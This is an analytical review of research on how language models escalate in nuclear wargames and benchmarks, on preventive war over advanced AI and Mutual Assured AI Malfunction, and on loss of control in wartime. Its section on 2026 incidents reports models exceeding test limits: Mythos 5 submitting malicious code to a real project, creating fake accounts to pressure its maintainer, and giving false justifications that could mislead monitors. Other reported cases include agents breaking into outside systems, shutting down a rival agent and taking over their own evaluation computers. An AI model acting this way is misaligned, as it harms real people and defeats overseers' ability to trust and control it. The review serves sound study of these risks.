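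The deadline may not be the only cause, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without. In one prompt, failing to strike first meant certain destruction. Another prompt included an enemy plan to overthrow the government and a statement that all options must be considered. Payne accepts that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. He mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back, but gives no numbers for them. Those rounds are some evidence that the deadline itself mattered.

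The models also made no concessions in about 650 choices, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may leave models able to learn to escalate but not to capitulate.

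The scoring offers a simpler explanation. A side that conceded would normally lose territory, and the rules did not reward peace. The models did not see each action's score, but they could see when they were losing territory. Testing whether a model would ever compromise requires a game in which compromise can leave both sides better off than fighting.

The same problem affects Payne's finding that nuclear strikes rarely made an opponent back down. The paper gives the rate at which opponents backed down as 18 percent in one place and 14 percent (4 of 28 cases) in another. Payne's essay *Shall we play a game?* (2026) gives 25 percent, which is the paper's figure for all nuclear-level moves, including signals. Whichever figure is right, a player that backed down in this game lost ground.

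### A benchmark of nuclear-policy questions

Payne's 21 games were too few to measure how consistent a model's choices are. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used separate prompts instead of back-and-forth games to collect far more data. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and 25 each about arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. Varying the country and some of the wording produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers.

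In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five actions: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended threatening nuclear force, not using it. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

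A model's behavior in one area poorly predicted its behavior in another. Gemini was the most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58 percent, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent, and refused to cooperate in 69 percent of its arms-control answers. Nearly every answer from every model advised against building nuclear weapons.

The models were also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same prompt all agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. If every prompt were equally uncertain, a model would give its usual answer about 84 percent of the time (0.845^5 ≈ 0.43), and an officer who asked once would get an unusual answer about one time in six. On 24 percent of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Part of this variation comes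 from the test itself, because Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options each time and let the models' output vary at random.

The country a model advised affected its recommendations more than the wording of the prompt did. Averaged across models, the share of nuclear recommendations was 31 percent when models advised North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and about 10 percent for the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the share significantly for only three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

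These differences between countries may reflect their actual nuclear policies. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and in a small sample of answers for China, a quarter mentioned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. But the pattern does not hold across studies. Elbaum and Panter describe an earlier benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, on foreign policy in general, in which the models were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain.

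In an informal test of newer models, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) found a stronger effect from changing the enemy's nationality. In one scenario, the only way to save 1,000 civilians was to destroy a missile battery, which would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese, 21 of 32 when they came from a fictional country and none of 32 when they were American. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. The test was small and published on a personal website, but it suggests a gap in the benchmark, which varied the country receiving the advice but did not test the effect of naming different enemies.

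### Asking in Japanese, and asking for restraint

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of a prompt affects a model's decision to launch nuclear weapons. The model advised one of two fictional countries competing for a resource, and only the country it advised had nuclear weapons. After nine fixed rounds of rising tension, the model had to choose a final move. According to the prompt, the country's leaders expected to win and the enemy could not retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Launching always guaranteed victory, but a country that was already well ahead did not need to launch.

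Touchent tested nine models, running each version 30 times. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each of four models launched, first in English and then in Japanese.

| Model | Country losing | Country level | Country winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 → 90 | 93 → 17 | 40 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 → 43 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 53 → 13 |
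| GPT-5.2 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 97 |

Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language, so Japanese made little difference to them. Where Japanese did reduce launches, the language of the model's reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. In the winning scenario, Claude Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs when the prompt was in English and told it to reason in English. It launched in 37 percent when the English prompt told it to reason in Japanese, and in 80 percent with a Japanese prompt and English reasoning.

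The launch rate in English was 40 percent without the instruction to reason in English and more than twice that with it, even though the model was already using English. This shows how sensitive these rates are to small changes in the prompt.

Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims. Claude's reasoning in Japanese often contained moral terms that the prompt lacked. In the English winning scenario, Claude Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning used such terms and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. This difference can't show that the moral language caused the restraint, because the model produced both together.

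Elbaum and Panter tried to reduce escalation in a simplified version of the 2024 wargame. They used Mistral-7B, a small open model that they expected to be hard to restrain because it had little safety training. They measured escalation with an average score, in which peaceful actions count as low as −2 and nuclear attacks as high as 60.

| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
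| Add a 50-word summary of research on escalation | not reported exactly | 8% |
| Ask the model to plan for unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Make its output almost free of randomness | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask it to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Asking the model to think about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear actions, which were already rare, with about six across ten runs of the unaltered game. Even with the most effective changes, the countries still escalated over the 14 days, though less steeply. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature, but ten runs per change on one small model is weak evidence for that. The result also weakens their argument, because if one added instruction can reduce escalation so easily, an officer who writes a more aggressive prompt could probably increase it.

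### Three explanations for the escalation

One explanation is that the models' behavior comes from tendencies they acquired in training. Payne thinks RLHF gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that gives way when defeat is certain. GPT-4-Base had no RLHF and escalated a lot, which fits the idea that RLHF restrains models. The large differences between models in the same situation also fit the training explanation. For example, when neither side was ahead in Touchent's English version, GPT-5.2 always launched and Claude Opus never did.

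Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, look for an explanation in the text the models were trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and there is much less writing on how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war after limited use. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private discussions that are absent from the training data. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on the 2024 wargame study, said that AI seems to understand escalation "but not de-escalation" (quoted in Tangermann).

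The Japanese results partly support this explanation, since each language has its own body of writing. But nobody outside the companies can inspect the training text, and if that text were the only cause, models trained on much the same material should behave more alike than they do.

Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, suspect that the design of the game leads AI players to escalate (*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, 2026). They had AI players run two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. In the first version, they held nuclear tests as demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, one side, Red, had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to settle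 the dispute on its own terms.

They ran each version only a few times, so this is weak evidence. If every run had a 30 percent chance of nuclear use regardless of Red's instructions, six runs in a row without nuclear use would still happen about one time in eight. Their set-up also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since it had no set goal and no menu, and they say they do not know which difference mattered.

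The other studies provide better evidence for their suspicion than their own runs do, because GPT-5.2 took part in three of them:

| Study | What GPT-5.2 faced | Nuclear choices |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question with five options | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns against an opponent | Tactical use or higher by 1 of 6 sides |
| Payne, deadline | 12 to 20 turns, with defeat final | Tactical use or higher by 8 of 8 sides |
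| Touchent | An order to win and an enemy that could not retaliate | Launch in 93 to 100% of runs |

The percentages in each row measure different things, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, a model that almost never recommends nuclear use in one test and nearly always launches in another does not have a fixed tendency to use nuclear weapons. The game's goals, rules and stakes must account for much of the difference.

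Payne's game also gave the models characters to play. One leader was unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks, so a model that acted recklessly in that role was partly following its instructions. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and that its habits stayed much the same in either role. The roles therefore don't explain the differences between models, though the game may still have made all of them more likely to escalate.

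Games built differently have produced milder results. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes hundreds of simulated runs of conflicts such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use tended to occur when a side was about to lose the war in its region, not when its survival was at stake, and it usually stayed limited. Most runs ended in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining. Keay notes that exercises with human players led to the same conclusion. However, the models' instructions included lessons from wargames, which makes this agreement weaker evidence. A similar project by the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative research institute in Washington, ran each scenario 100 times with GPT-5.1 while randomly varying conditions such as the leaders' appetite for risk, so the spread of its results partly reflects the range of conditions its designers chose.

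The three explanations can all be partly right. Training text shapes a model's tendencies, later training changes them, and the game determines which ones appear. How much each contributes matters because a problem in the model calls for different training, while a problem in the game means that some of the alarming results are due more to the test than to the model.

### The experiment that would separate them

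League and Dawson propose using a single scenario and one model version that its developer cannot update midway. Researchers would create four versions of the game by varying whether the prompt gives a side a goal and whether the model picks moves from a menu or writes its own.

If the goal drives escalation, nuclear use should be higher in both versions with a goal. If the menu drives it, nuclear use should be higher in both versions with a menu, perhaps because listing nuclear strikes makes them seem like normal moves. If nuclear use is common in all four versions, the cause more likely lies in the model or its training text. League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough. With 100 runs of each version, a gap of 20 percentage points between two versions would be hard to attribute to chance.

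To separate the effects of a model's later training from those of the text it learned from, researchers could compare the model before and after RLHF in the same game. They could also train a copy of the model further on writing about restraint and ways of ending wars, then see whether it escalates less. The second test would show whether Panda and Reddie are right to ask strategists to write more on those subjects. Both tests need access that companies rarely grant to their best models, though researchers can run them on open ones.

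Repeating a game many times does not remove a bias that every run shares. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, the AI player for France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. A thousand runs would have produced the same invasion, because the AI was following the history books rather than the situation on the board. A model playing a nuclear crisis could be repeating Cold War strategy in the same way.

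### From playing a leader to advising one

Panda and Reddie argue that researchers can learn about models from games between them, but very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. League and Dawson largely agree, but reply that people and AI systems will increasingly make decisions in such crises together, so the AI's contribution is worth studying too.

The studies are most useful as a warning to test such a contribution under time pressure. One model looked restrained without a deadline but became one of the most aggressive players when it had one. Tong Zhao, a nuclear security expert at Princeton whom Jacobs quotes, expects military planners to have stronger reasons to rely on AI when time is very short. If that finding holds and Zhao is right, officers would rely on a model most under the time pressure that changes its advice most. A military that tested its model only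 with calm, open-ended questions would miss that change.

A staff tool has its own instructions, documents and working language, and any of these might change its answers as much as switching to Japanese did. Jensen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the complete system that officers will use. Companies replace their models every few months, so a result for Claude Sonnet 4 may not hold for its successors.

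Other features of the games make them a poor guide to the advice models would give in a real crisis. Touchent presented the launch decision as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use, so the launch rates don't account for refusals an official might encounter. Fixed menus also exclude responses that models might otherwise give. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers, often to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

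The benchmark's low rate of nuclear use is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a nuclear threat alone can do harm. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools so quick to suggest nuclear threats could help make such threats seem normal.

None of the nuclear studies had people make decisions after receiving a model's advice. The closest evidence is the West Point experiment, in which cadets recognising aircraft gave up roughly one in nine of their correct answers when an AI contradicted them. If officials yielded that often to a model that wrongly urged a nuclear threat in 20 percent of crises, its advice would change the decision in about 2 percent of crises. But recognising aircraft is very different from deciding whether to threaten nuclear war, and officials might yield far less often, or more often if they were exhausted and out of time. To measure the effect, researchers would have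 to give experienced officials the same crisis with and without a model's advice and compare their decisions. Jensen and colleagues list this kind of research among the work still to do.

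## War over advanced AI and loss of control in wartime

AI could also cause a catastrophe in which nuclear weapons are not the main danger. A state that expects a rival's AI to bring lasting dominance might attack while it still can. War, or the fear of it, might also lead states to deploy powerful AI with less testing and wider authority, and people might lose control of it. The risk of war over AI depends mainly on what leaders believe about the technology, while the risk of losing control depends on how AI systems behave and how well people supervise them.

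### The argument for attacking early

Both dangers concern systems more capable than those armed forces use today. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, and superintelligence means AI that does nearly all of it far better. The case for attacking a rival before it builds such a system is a commitment problem, like the one in which a declining state fights because a rising state can't bind itself to share later. It has five premises:

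1. Superintelligence would give the state that controls it a decisive and lasting military advantage.
2. That state could not make a believable promise to leave its rivals alone.
3. Its rivals would see the advantage coming while they could still act.
4. An attack would stop the project, or delay it long enough to matter.
5. The expected cost of attacking would be lower than the expected cost of waiting.

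In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) support the first premise with the idea of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The leading state might then find its rival's submarines or build a working missile shield before the rival could respond.

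There are serious reasons to doubt this premise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that James Fearon, who wrote the standard account of the commitment problem, thinks countermeasures could defeat such weapons even if a superintelligence designed them. Others point out that a brilliant design still has to go through procurement and production, and that spies might soon steal it. Gaining dominance over a state with a large nuclear arsenal therefore looks much less likely than gaining a big lead in AI.

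But a state could start a war over a false belief. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out the conditions that would push governments towards an attack. A later version, quoted by the newsletter Import AI, finds the danger greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. These expectations may differ from what AI can do.

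Suppose a state assigns a loss of 100 to being dominated by a rival and the same loss to a nuclear war. A military strike would stop the rival's project half the time but carry a 20 percent chance of nuclear war, an expected loss of 20. Secret sabotage would stop the project only 20 percent of the time but carry an expected loss of just 2. The table adds each option's expected loss to the expected loss from the remaining risk of being dominated.

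| Chance that the rival's project brings dominance | Expected loss from waiting | From sabotage | From a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 6 | 22.5 |
| 30% | 30 | 26 | 35 |
| 70% | 70 | 58 | 55 |

With these numbers, waiting is best when the probability of danger is below 10 percent, sabotage is best between 10 and 60 percent, and a strike is best above 60 percent. A government would therefore need to be much surer of the danger to choose war than to choose sabotage.

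The second premise matters because a believable promise of restraint would lower these expected losses. If a leading state could convince its rival that the chance of it abusing its advantage was only one in three, the 70 percent in the last row would fall to about 23 percent, and the rival would expect to lose more by striking than by waiting. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could make such a promise. It concludes that this would be hard if adversaries were very confident that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it against them, but that it could work well if they were unsure. Such a promise would not help if the rival mainly feared that the United States would lose control of its own AI.

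The United States watched the Soviet Union and China approach their first nuclear weapons and attacked neither, which offers some comfort. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. However, the first Soviet and Chinese bombs did not threaten to disarm the United States, so these cases don't show what a government would do if it expected permanent defeat.

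### Whether leaders believe it

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. Official statements from late 2026 are more mixed.

President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In September, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a hoax, according to the Associated Press. By early November, Reuters reported that he did not object to guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management, but had rejected robust regulation.

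In November, the Chinese Communist Party's main theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay saying that the most advanced AI models were already showing signs of slipping out of human control and that a runaway improvement in AI could put human survival at risk. The essay is not government policy, but the party probably allowed its publication deliberately.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly said that it would use force to stop the other's AI. Some of their behaviour also suggests that they don't yet expect AI to give either side a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which would be strange if it thought those chips might soon determine who ruled the world. The paper also finds little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence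 and traces most talk of such a race to Americans, including technology companies that benefit from it.

American officials already treat some AI models as a security matter. In June 2026, the government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which forced the company to suspend access. The government lifted the controls by the end of the month, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

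A war purely over AI seems unlikely for now. AI could more easily worsen an existing dispute, especially the one over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A government undecided about fighting for the island might choose to if it thought the outcome would settle who led in AI.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The threat of sabotage could keep the peace, according to Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Under the proposal, if any state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project, and no state would make the bid because it would know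 this.

Rivals could choose from a ladder of measures:

- Spy on the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
- Secretly damage the training process, so that the finished model performs badly.
- Openly attack data centres or their power plants by cyber means.
- Bomb the data centres.
- Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They argue that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the great powers' position, because large AI projects are easy to sabotage and no state would tolerate a rival's project that threatened its survival. To keep the arrangement stable, they want governments to make the escalation ladder clear to one another, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services.

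Critics object that AI development has no obvious point at which to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that each side would therefore watch the other with an intensity close to paranoia. An intelligence recursion is the natural candidate for a red line, but AI can take over research gradually, which makes the line hard to define. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, records that the company changed its threshold for automated AI research between two risk reports.

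Poor visibility makes this worse, because satellites can show a data centre but not what its computers are training. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies is easy and that inspection could fill the gaps, perhaps using AI programs that examine a project and report only whether it breaks the rules. They admit that such programs are still speculative.

Access to a developer's private data may not be enough to establish whether its models have crossed a given threshold. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used extensive private data from Anthropic for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A foreign intelligence service without the company's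 cooperation would have trouble reaching a firmer conclusion.

Destroying a project might also be harder than MAIM assumes. An attack on one data centre does not erase what researchers have learned, and a company can keep copies of a model elsewhere. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects sabotage to slow AI down rather than stop it permanently. It also warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack, states could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, would raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars and would still leave it vulnerable to insiders and hackers. They suggest that states agree not to fortify such sites, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972.

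The strategy also asks AI developers to improve security so that terrorists can't steal dangerous models, but every improvement makes spying and sabotage harder for other states. Developers could in principle build security that stops a criminal gang but not a foreign intelligence service. It would be difficult to maintain for long, especially as AI gets better at finding and fixing software flaws.

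The most serious objection to MAIM is the risk of escalation. A state with second-strike capability can wait out a nuclear warning and still retaliate. Under MAIM, a state cannot safely wait, because a rival that finished its superintelligence might gain the power to prevent any attack. It would therefore feel pressure to act on uncertain information. Clear communication and remote data centres could limit the damage but would not remove that pressure.

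Secret sabotage avoids open conflict but weakens deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps to hide an attack. A developer that does not know its model was sabotaged has no reason to stop trying, and one whose model fails for ordinary reasons might blame a rival and retaliate.

MAIM explains well why states might sabotage one another's AI. It is less convincing as a source of stability, because leaders would have to recognise the critical moment from poor evidence and then keep the resulting conflict small. The inspections it calls for would be valuable even without the threat of attack.

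### How war could weaken human control

People could also lose control of AI built by their own side. Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways this could happen: society could come to depend on AI so heavily that nobody could switch it off, someone could deliberately release a dangerous system, or automated AI research could advance faster than its safeguards. War could make dependence and hasty research more likely.

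A military would come to depend on AI through decisions that each seem sensible. A commander lets a program sort intelligence because there is too much to read, then lets it assign weapons because the enemy's software does so faster than people can. The staff who did this work move to other jobs, and eventually the force would be unable to fight with the program switched off.

War could lead people to tolerate more evidence of a fault in an AI system, even if the system itself has not changed, because shutting it down may do more harm in battle than in peacetime. Suppose a loss of control would do 100 units of harm and shutting down a suspicious system in peacetime would do 5. A careful commander should shut it down if the chance of a loss of control is above 5 percent. If shutting it down in the middle of a battle would do 60 units of harm, the commander should, by the same reasoning, keep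 it running until the chance passes 60 percent.

Fear of defeat could have a similar effect on research. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which competitors deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it on average, because they expect to lose more if a rival deploys first. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast the double-digit risk that officials in an AI race might accept with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and a 10 percent risk would be more than 30,000 times as high.

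*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how an AGI ordered to defend networks could attack any system it judged hostile, and how one responsible for deterrence could treat ambiguous signals as threats requiring an immediate response. These examples are hypothetical, but recent tests give some idea of how current models behave when a task leads them to exceed its limits.

### What models did in 2026

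In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a common kind of hacking exercise, retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

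The test's setup made misbehaviour more likely. Cyber Daily reports that the institute set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The testers also assumed they did not need to tell the models to avoid deceiving people.

Later experiments suggest that these mistakes were not the whole explanation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the attacks did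 not become less frequent when the researchers edited the summary of its earlier work to make clear that the target was a real person outside the test.

Mythos 5 was an extreme case. Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, the model began the attack in 83 percent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. But Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from several companies. They warn that false justifications could make monitoring harder, because a supervisor who reads a model's reasoning may find a harmless explanation for a harmful act.

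Other cases from the same year were similar. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Agents being tested at OpenAI also broke into external systems, and one justified continuing partly with the words "task impossible, peers doing it", according to The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026).

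The searches that followed also show how hard it is to supervise AI at scale. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of model activity and found three of its four incidents. The fourth was in a set of records it had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, found no other case as serious.

### How much the safety reviews can promise

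Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent in one experiment where several agents competed in the same workspace.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Limited capability is weak reassurance because it will not last as models improve.

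The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although it made no redactions.

AISI tested models on hacking exercises that included no weapons, commanders or classified networks, and METR reviewed one company's account of its own models. Neither examined military use, so their results can't show how often a military system would exceed its orders or whether officers would notice in time.

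Some conditions of the AISI test could still recur in war. Armed forces would want safeguards against hacking turned off for offensive cyber operations, and they sometimes set objectives that nobody can achieve within the rules. Other conditions would be safer. Many military networks are not connected to the internet, which alone would have prevented the attack on the software project.

### Obedience and ordinary error

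Armed forces also have strong reasons to reject AI that ignores orders. Soldiers will not trust a drone that picks its own mission, and a weapon loses its military value when a general loses control of it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how much the Pentagon dislikes even the possibility of a supplier's model refusing an instruction.

This pressure protects better against systems that refuse tasks than against systems that break limits to complete them. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 was still trying to complete its assigned task but disregarded the limit on how to do so. A military that judged its systems mainly by whether they completed their missions might reward that behaviour, and discover the problem only when a system broke an important limit, such as by attacking a network that also served nuclear forces.

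The economist Daron Acemoglu argues in The Korea Times that such incidents result from poor training rather than from machines being too advanced to control. He says developers reward models for narrow measures such as completing tasks and pleasing users, which encourages cheating and overconfidence. He sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if developers train and monitor them better. However, a government in a hurry to win a war might not improve either training or monitoring.

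Research by Anthropic staff supports the related view that advanced AI will fail more like faulty industrial equipment than like a schemer. The researchers found that a model's errors become less consistent as tasks get harder. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, objects that the study compared models' answers with known test answers, which don't exist for real decisions in changing circumstances. The AISI replays also fit the finding poorly. Mythos 5 chose the same attack most of the time, and its false justifications always favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated.

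In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can, and thinks an attempt could succeed as early as 2027. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and is a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. He argues that the OpenAI incident, in which agents took over the computers running their own evaluation, unfolded much as a takeover would. But it lacked two important steps: the agents did not treat people as obstacles, and they did not try to seize full control. The incident is therefore good evidence that agents can break out of a test, but much weaker evidence that they would try to overthrow a government.

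The sceptics better explain what models have done so far. Their explanation is less reassuring in war than in an office, because an erratic program with access to weapons could widen a conflict without having any goal of its own. That would be a loss of control only if people could no longer stop the program, and none of these studies tested whether they could on a military network.

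## How probable nuclear war is and how many it would kill

No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, so nobody can estimate its probability from past cases. Researchers instead count the years without such a war, multiply the probabilities of each step in a scenario, or ask forecasters. Their estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Estimates of the death toll vary just as widely, mainly because scientists disagree about how much smoke from burning cities would reach the upper atmosphere.

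### Counting the years without a war

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the probability of an event that has never happened. If the event has not occurred in n independent tries, its probability per try is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. For 80 years without a nuclear war, the upper limit is 3/80, or 3.75 percent a year.

An older rule, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives a single estimate by adding two imaginary years, one with a nuclear war and one without, to the 80 years that had none. That gives (0 + 1)/(80 + 2), or about 1.2 percent a year. The rule assumes that every annual risk from 0 to 100 percent was equally plausible at the start. Someone who began by thinking nuclear war unlikely would get a lower figure.

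| Annual risk | Chance of 80 years without a war | Chance of a war in the next 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 45% | 22% |
| 2% | 20% | 40% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 61% |

The record of 80 years without nuclear war is evidence against the last row of the table but fits the other rows reasonably well. Even with a 2 percent annual risk, the chance of going 80 years without a nuclear war would be about one in five.

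It is also unclear which past events to count. The Forecasting Research Institute found that most participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament started from zero nuclear catastrophes, while others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team wrote that this choice could change the estimate tenfold or more. The starting date is debatable too, since a war between two nuclear-armed states became possible only when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The calculation also treats every year as equally dangerous, although 1962 surely carried more risk than 1995.

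### Multiplying the steps

Another method breaks the path to war into steps and estimates each one. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, did this for a single path in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). Hellman assumed that events capable of causing a crisis like the one over Cuba occur in 6 percent of years, and that a third of them do cause one. He then put the chance that such a crisis leads to nuclear use at 10 to 50 percent, and gave the same range for the chance that nuclear use leads to full-scale war:

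annual risk = 0.06 × 1/3 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5)

The result runs from 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year. The high end is twenty-five times the low end because the calculation multiplies two ranges that each span a factor of five, and adding more steps would usually widen the range further. The calculation also leaves out every other path to nuclear war, such as a false alarm when there is no crisis, so the total risk could be higher than Hellman's figures.

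### Near misses and survivors

Near misses seem to provide data on the probability of nuclear war that past wars do not. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some participants listed near misses and estimated the probability that each would have ended in nuclear war. The result depends heavily on those estimates. If there were ten near misses, the chance that at least one would have caused a war is about 10 percent if each had a 1 percent chance of doing so, and 65 percent if each had a 10 percent chance.

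No agreed method exists for choosing between those numbers or deciding which incidents belong on the list. When officers dismiss a false warning within minutes, as they did in June 1980, the episode can be evidence of danger or of working safeguards. Governments keep some incidents secret, which makes the list too short, and people who recount incidents sometimes exaggerate them.

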